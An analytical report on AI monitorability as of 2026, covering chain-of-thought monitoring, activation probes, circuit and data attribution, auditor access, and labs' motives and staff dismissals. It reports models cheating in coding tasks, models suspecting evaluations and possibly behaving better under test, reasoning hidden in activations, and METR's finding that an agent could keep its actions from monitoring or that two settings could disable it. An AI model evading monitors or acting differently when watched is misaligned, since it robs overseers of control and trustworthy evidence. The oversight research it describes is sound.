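In OpenAI's 2025 coding experiments, where the model often wrote that it was cheating, reading the reasoning helped the monitor. But a model that gives a plausible reason for its action may lead the monitor to judge the action legitimate. Another risk, according to AISI, is that models from the same family may share blind spots. AISI could not compare Astra with another company's model as a monitor, because OpenAI had temporarily allowed it to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models.

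One result from one simulation doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. A gap of 32 percentage points could arise by chance with twenty violations, but that would be very unlikely with a hundred. The figures also leave out false alarms. If the reasoning helped the monitor recognise honest work, a company might accept some of the extra misses, though probably not this many.

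As a fairly simple precaution, a company could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions and reasoning together, and respond to a flag from either. In AISI's setting, that pair would have missed no more than 19%, because the actions-only monitor would have caught the rest. The company would have to pay for two monitors and handle the false alarms from both.

### Activations and safety cases

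In September 2026 OpenAI, which had once dismissed activations as illegible, listed activation monitoring first among the alternatives to reading the chain of thought. It also mentioned "confessions", in which a model reports on its own behaviour. OpenAI wrote that the Astra results underscored the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. According to draganover, Anthropic is also discussing a move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's shift supports the idea that product architecture influences a laboratory's choice of method. The company relied on text while its models did most of their hard reasoning in text, and it became more interested in activations as that changed.

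OpenAI also said it would not let monitorability fall further than a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not give a value for the limit. In November Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Laboratories would not pass the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The Free Press Journal reports that he expects new capabilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.7, and that OpenAI doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

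OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases in frontier training gives monitoring a formal role. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an agent in training, the argument might be that the agent is unlikely to attempt serious harm, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop it in time. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases and says that it can come from actions or activations as well as from chains of thought. Each source needs its own evidence, and if chains of thought become less informative, the safety case has to rely more on evidence from actions and activations.

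Some of that evidence is hard to get from tests. Exame describes another OpenAI study from November, in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions OpenAI examined. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a safety case that relies on test results will overstate how safe the model is in use. OpenAI could at least count these suspicions because they appeared in the written reasoning. A model that reasons more in its activations could have the same suspicion without writing it down.

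## 2024 to 2026: who has the access each method needs

Circuit analysis, data attribution and chain-of-thought monitoring all depend on inputs that the developer controls. For example, because OpenAI has Astra's weights, it can search the model's activations for a suspicion that doesn't appear in its written output. OpenAI's customers can't do this, and an outside auditor can do it only if OpenAI agrees.

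A chain-of-thought monitor needs only text. Probes and steering need activations, which anyone with the weights can compute. Circuit analysis also needs gradients, because the software that draws an attribution graph works backwards from the output to the features. Influence functions need gradients for the output and for every training example considered, so they also need the training corpus.

Some attribution methods also use the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Common optimisers keep a running average, *v*, of each weight's squared gradient. They divide the gradient by √*v* so that a weight with small gradients still moves. If a passage gives two weights the same gradient of 0.02, and *v* is 0.0004 for the first and 0.000004 for the second, the corrected gradients are 1 and 10, so the passage moves the second weight ten times as far. Google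 DeepMind's TrackStar makes a correction of this kind. Researchers who have the final weights but not *v* must estimate *v* from the training data, if they have that data.

| Input | Methods that need it | Developer | Invited auditor | API customer | User of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Yes | Yes, with conditions | Usually a summary | Yes |
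| Activations | Probes, steering, circuit analysis | Yes | By agreement | No | Yes |
| Weights | Computing activations and gradients | Yes | By agreement | No | Yes |
| Gradients | Attribution graphs, influence functions | Yes | By agreement | No | Yes |
| Training corpus | Data attribution, data ablations | Yes | Selected parts, by agreement | No | Only if the developer published it |
| Optimiser state | Some data attribution | Yes, if saved | Unclear | No | Only if the developer published it |

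### Why customers get summaries

Reasoning text is by far the easiest of these inputs to share. It is small, and anyone can read it without special software. For a model with 100 layers and a residual stream of 10,000 numbers per layer, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes as text, while the residual stream for the same tokens takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

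A model's chain of thought is also the input that rivals can use most directly. In a process called distillation, a competitor can send a model many questions, record its reasoning and answers, and train another model to predict that text. The second model learns more from the reasoning than from a bare answer such as "42", because the reasoning shows each step. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on reasoning text from its R1 model, and their maths scores rose sharply.

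OpenAI has shown customers summaries of its models' reasoning since o1. Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full in February 2025, but began summarising long reasoning with Claude 4 in May. Google replaced Gemini 2.5's raw thoughts with summaries that month. All three companies had roughly the same policy within nine months of o1's release, although they disagreed about how much safety work to base on the reasoning text.

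Concern about copying continued in October 2026, when Mowshowitz reported "massive fraudulent distillation" and a flaw in OpenAI's API that the company had fixed. According to Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI said in November that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for that model.

Hiding the raw chain of thought makes customers dependent on the developer's monitoring. A business that runs a coding agent on one of these models can't apply its own monitor to the original reasoning, and the summary may omit an important sentence. Researchers have a similar problem with OpenAI's monitorability evaluations. Guan and colleagues released the tests that didn't rely on private or restricted data, and hoped other developers would use them to report on their own models. Outsiders can run these tests on open models, but they would need the raw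 chains of thought to check OpenAI's scores for its own models.

### Open weights and donated tools

Researchers outside the companies can trace circuits only in models whose weights they can download, and the work is much easier if someone else has already trained the transcoders. The first public graphs of Gemma relied on Anthropic's method and on Google DeepMind's model and transcoders.

An outsider can use these tools to run a complete experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, but a customer of Claude could not run the same experiment on Claude. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe such an experiment by Hanna and Mueller, which used fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". This could continue with "he was arrested", if the suspect changed the file, or with "was discarded", if the file is the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller found features that track where a clause ends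 and which word is a subject. When they altered those features, the model continued the sentence differently.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that the mechanisms found in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A weak model may lack the behaviour a safety researcher wants to explain, in which case better tools won't help.

Researchers can use fewer models for training-data attribution, because most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private for legal and commercial reasons. The Pythia and OLMo families are important exceptions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its Pythia models with the training data, the order in which each model saw it, and 154 saved copies from different points in training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Xiao and Aranguri's retraining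 experiment on OLMo 2 was possible only because the institute had released both the preference pairs and the model from before it was trained on them.

Meta hasn't published Llama 3's training data, so Choe and colleagues had to search other text when they tested their compression method on that model. Such a test can measure speed and show whether the results look relevant, but it can't identify the text the model learned from.

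As a compromise, a developer could offer to run the attribution on an output the auditor submits and return only short descriptions of the most influential documents. The corpus would stay private, but the auditor would have to trust the developer's calculation.

### Do the findings carry over?

Some findings appear in both closed and open models. The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" appeared in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B, and four open models had features similar to the persona features that OpenAI found in GPT-4o.

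Other results from small models would have misled anyone who relied on them. If Anthropic's 2023 attribution study had tested only the smallest model, it would have suggested that models merely match phrases. OLMo-3-7B lost control over its chain of thought during reinforcement learning, which looked reassuring until OpenAI's November study suggested the opposite.

Developers may also deliberately limit what an open model can do. Mowshowitz reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, told users its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro has less offensive cyber capability than its training process could produce. The precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders can't use the model to study that capability at its most dangerous level.

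Methods probably transfer between models better than findings about particular mechanisms do. For example, a team can develop a probe on Gemma and rebuild it for Gemini. But someone still has to repeat the tests on the frontier model, and only the developer and the outsiders it gives access to can do that.

### What auditors could see in 2026

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack depended on internal OpenAI material, including the agents' chains of thought. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed method for such investigations also includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. An outsider who has only the model's answers couldn't do either of these.

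From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. Each sent one researcher. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

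METR found that an agent could keep hundreds of its recent actions from being checked by OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. It also estimated that the system could cover only about 75% to 94% of what OpenAI's internal agents did when running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI was already expanding the system and says it has patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the patches. A full copy of the model's weights would not have revealed these flaws, because they were in the software and settings around the model.

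The UK AI Security Institute had the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to analyse that reasoning. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame. The request is understandable if OpenAI wanted to keep the text off a rival's servers, but it also ruled out an open-weight monitor running on the institute's own computers, which would not have sent the text to anyone else.

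In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues drew on the institute's tests of unreleased models to report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Outsiders could hardly have tracked this without early access, which the institute doesn't always get. Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share further models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro's article was published.

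### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an Anthropic employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

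Six METR employees followed in October, on stronger terms. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can only require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Groups in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

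OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that their access was "nothing like employee level".

| Evaluator | Subject and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices; tools similar to those of internal risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, model architecture |
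| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records | A narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the alignment tests used after training | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
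| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could greatly affect monitorability. When *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth, outsiders could not check how much the design let the model reason without writing. METR might face the same problem with a future Claude. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but that the company says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

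OpenAI's terms restrict how evaluators communicate. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to attest. The evaluators can't use the company's Slack, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said these conditions make it easy for the company to hide things. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

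Better access also won't establish how far a test result applies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that evaluators can learn much from results beyond the settings they tested.

### Does access explain the laboratories' choices?

Access explains little about why the three companies weight these methods differently. Each has the weights, gradients, training data and unedited reasoning of its own models, so each could use any of the methods. Timing may have made a small difference, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and could start studying chains of thought before Anthropic released its own in February 2025. That advantage had largely gone by July 2025, when researchers from all three companies signed the joint paper on monitorability, but the companies'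 priorities still differed.

Access explains the work on data attribution particularly poorly, because the companies hold the training corpora but most of the newer techniques came from outside them. Lack of access has limited what outside groups can test, but evidently not what they choose to study.

Access has a much stronger effect on which claims outsiders can check. Outsiders can test Anthropic's circuit-tracing method on Gemma but can't repeat its experiments on Haiku. They can run OpenAI's monitorability tests on open models, but they need OpenAI's permission to read Astra's reasoning. If future models do more of their reasoning in their activations, auditors will learn less from the text that OpenAI now lets some of them read. OpenAI would then have to give auditors access to the model's internals, as it has begun to do with Goodfire, for them to have the same chance of finding a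 problem.

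## 2024 to 2026: publicity, recruiting and credibility as motives

If each company could use any of these methods, its choices may partly reflect how the work looks to outsiders. Three separate claims are easily confused here: that striking interpretability results improve a laboratory's reputation, that they attract researchers, and that the laboratory chooses the work, or presents it in a certain way, to gain those benefits.

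Press coverage, or customers' opinions before and after a publication, could support the claim about reputation. For recruiting, the best evidence would be job applications and the reasons new employees give for joining. The claim about motive needs evidence of how a laboratory makes decisions, such as internal documents or a pattern of choices that is hard to explain unless it wanted publicity.

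A benefit alone is weak evidence of a motive, because good research also attracts attention. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to choose projects for publicity or for scientific merit. If a publicity-driven laboratory would produce a striking demonstration 90% of the time and a merit-driven one 60%, seeing a demonstration raises the probability of the publicity motive only from 50% to 60%. If a publicity-driven laboratory would publish a detailed account of its own failure 20% of the time and a merit-driven one 60%, seeing such an account lowers that probability from 50% to 25%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why behaviour that disadvantages a laboratory is more informative about its motives.

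### Golden Gate Claude

On 23 May 2024, two days after Templeton and colleagues published the features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic opened an altered version of the model to the public for about a day. The company had fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at a high level. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked what it looked like, it tended to describe itself as the bridge.

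Anthropic said it wanted people to see what its interpretability work could do, so publicity was an open purpose of the demonstration. That reveals little about why the company did the research, since it had already trained the dictionary and the demonstration needed only one feature from it. The same work had found features for deception and security flaws, which matter more for safety, but Anthropic picked a harmless and funny one. Either a wish for attention or reluctance to give the public a deceptive model would explain that choice.

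The demonstration also left open whether steering was useful, since a prompt telling Claude to keep mentioning the bridge might have looked much the same to users. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* examined this question by testing 29 features related to social bias. Moderate steering could change the model's bias scores without much loss of ability. But some features also affected biases they had no obvious connection with, and strong steering made the model less capable. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish these results if it had cared only about publicity.

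### Headlines about circuits

The circuit papers of March 2025 attracted wide coverage. *MIT Technology Review* ran the headline "Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model", and VentureBeat promised in its headline to reveal how AI "thinks". Neither headline mentioned that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

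Anthropic called its own summary *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a title that encourages the same reading as the headlines, which Anthropic did not write. In the summary, Anthropic also warned that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and took hours of human effort. At the end, it invited readers to apply for jobs on the team.

This is good evidence that the work brought Anthropic favourable attention and that the company used it to recruit, but it doesn't show how many people applied as a result. The title is some evidence that Anthropic chose its words for a wide audience, though the warnings make it hard to argue that the company hid the method's limits.

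### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has been fairly open about the commercial value of safety. In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei wrote that the company would try to use the research for commercial advantage, and encouraged competitors to invest more if they wanted to prevent this. He later argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, the company warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

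*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of the prospectus in which Anthropic called the returns on safety research unclear and did not disclose how much it was spending. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. That figure doesn't separate interpretability from other safety work. Because it measures only computing power, it may also understate the effort that goes into circuit analysis, which takes up a lot of analysts' time.

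In the same draft, Anthropic warned that models' awareness of being evaluated was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Its researchers had used steering to investigate this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the company evidently did not tell investors that they had solved it.

Such warnings are weaker evidence of candour than they look, because a company selling shares has to disclose serious risks and a warning can protect it if investors sue later. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that 93 of the 335 pages in the filing of 26 October dealt with risk factors. Anthropic had more freedom in describing its aims. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose".

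In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect costly safety work to win over investors. On the day of the listing, however, its president, Daniela Amodei, emphasised the company's "safety-first" culture in a speech at the stock exchange, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

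New shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic abandon unprofitable research, such as work on circuits, if the founders want to continue it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board.

### Why researchers join

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community because of the company's founding mission. Many of them must have joined before the company published its first large set of features in 2023, so the mission seems to have been the main attraction, rather than any particular result.

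Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 supports the same conclusion. When he left OpenAI, he complained that his safety team was "struggling for compute" and that products had taken priority over safety, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He did not mention a preference for studying a model's internals.

Some outsiders see Anthropic's mission as a recruiting strategy. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who thinks the company offers researchers the chance to build something extraordinarily powerful while seeing themselves as people who care about its dangers. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to share its employees' values because it wants to retain its staff. This is plausible, but a company whose leaders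 sincerely held those values would face the same pressure. Interpretability research may help Anthropic recruit by giving candidates a concrete sign that the company means what it says, though there is little direct evidence that it has this effect.

If Anthropic meant its research to keep the goodwill of the wider safety community, the research has not been enough. By the time of the share sale, some prominent safety researchers had openly broken with the company. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

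### Negative results and prestige

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published results that made its own work from the previous year look less valuable. Publishing them is hard to explain as publicity for sparse autoencoders. It may have helped the team's reputation, because researchers respect colleagues who report failures, but the team could not have counted on that.

The team probably did not change direction only to prove its usefulness to Google, although some of the company's later work, such as the probes that screen prompts to Gemini, fits that motive. The team gave technical reasons for the change, and its stated goal was to make artificial general intelligence safe. Its leading example of a proxy task, finding a secret aim in a model, has no obvious use in a current product. It also released Gemma Scope 2 after deciding that such tools were no longer a research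 priority. The release may have made Gemma more attractive to researchers, but a team concerned only with its value to Google's products would probably have spent the effort elsewhere.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has made the broader charge that prestige kept the field on one approach for too long. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks may be too complex to explain through small mechanisms. They recommend working from the top down, starting with how a model represents whole concepts. Hendrycks had helped develop a method of this kind, so he had a stake in the recommendation. But his preference has held up fairly well in practice, since the laboratories' deployed safeguards and several of their audits use probes or steering directions.

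Google DeepMind's team also came to believe that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, but that doesn't show that prestige was the cause. Sparse autoencoders looked promising in 2024, existing scores made it easy to report progress on them, and the team thought many researchers simply enjoyed exploratory work. Blaming prestige would require evidence that researchers or funders kept choosing the approach after privately coming to doubt it. Google DeepMind's quick retreat suggests that prestige was not enough to keep at least one leading group working on it.

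Letting curiosity guide some of the work also has a scientific justification. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic argued in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that researchers in a young field can learn from observations before they know what to measure. Some patterns are so intricate that they are unlikely to come from measurement error. Two findings support this view. Claude turned out to plan its rhymes, when the researchers had expected something else, and OpenAI's persona features linked insecure code to villainous characters that nobody had thought to look for. Both findings would have made good publicity, but they also changed what researchers believed about the models.

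### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's reputation for monitoring suffered most from a dispute about its staff. Around 1 October 2026 the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni, two of the best-known advocates of monitoring, were listed first and second on the 2025 joint paper on monitorability. OpenAI hired them after the paper appeared.

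The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI:

- Korbak said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry.
- Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.
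- Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake within minutes.

Korbak believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The three had also been pressing for industry-wide commitments to preserve that ability. They denied internal rumours that they had tipped off *The Information* about Astra.

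OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed that preserving monitorability required an industry-wide commitment, and listed its publications on the subject. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that OpenAI gave no further details of what the three had done.

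The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. An employer may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, but Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would also have a strong incentive to deny it. The differences between the reasons given for the three employees aren't suspicious in themselves, since each employee could have broken a different rule.

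The case also doesn't show that OpenAI had given up on monitorability. In a post included in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak worried that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. But in November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and published its own discouraging study of monitorability.

OpenAI's publications do not fully address its critics' objections, however. The three researchers wanted the company to stop making changes that reduce monitorability for as long as it relies on monitoring, and a company can publish excellent research on a problem while selling a model that makes the problem worse. Whatever OpenAI intended, the dismissals may also discourage remaining employees from objecting, and outsiders depend on those employees to learn about such decisions early.

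### What the laboratories gave up

Admitting limits is one of the smaller sacrifices a lab can make. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model's monitorability had declined, and was strongly criticized for it. But the UK AI Security Institute had also been testing the model, so OpenAI might have struggled to keep the decline quiet.

Delaying a release can cost far more. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did badly in safety evaluations. Amodei cited Anthropic's delay of Mythos, its strict filtering of biological information and its refusal to sell to companies based in China as examples of its willingness to bear costs. He was answering Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, whose own list included Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause and its heavy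 spending on speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Amodei's examples were expensive but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

These decisions are evidence of how seriously a company takes safety in general, but they give almost no indication of why it prefers circuit analysis to chain-of-thought monitoring. A laboratory could delay a dangerous model for sincere reasons and still choose its research topics for prestige.

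Spending on work that makes a poor demonstration is a closer test of whether publicity is the motive. Anthropic's influence-function study was mostly difficult mathematics, and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are far too inefficient to sell. Anthropic could also have published impressive pictures of circuits and kept its circuit-tracing tools private, but it released the tools, which made it easier for outsiders to find faults in the method.
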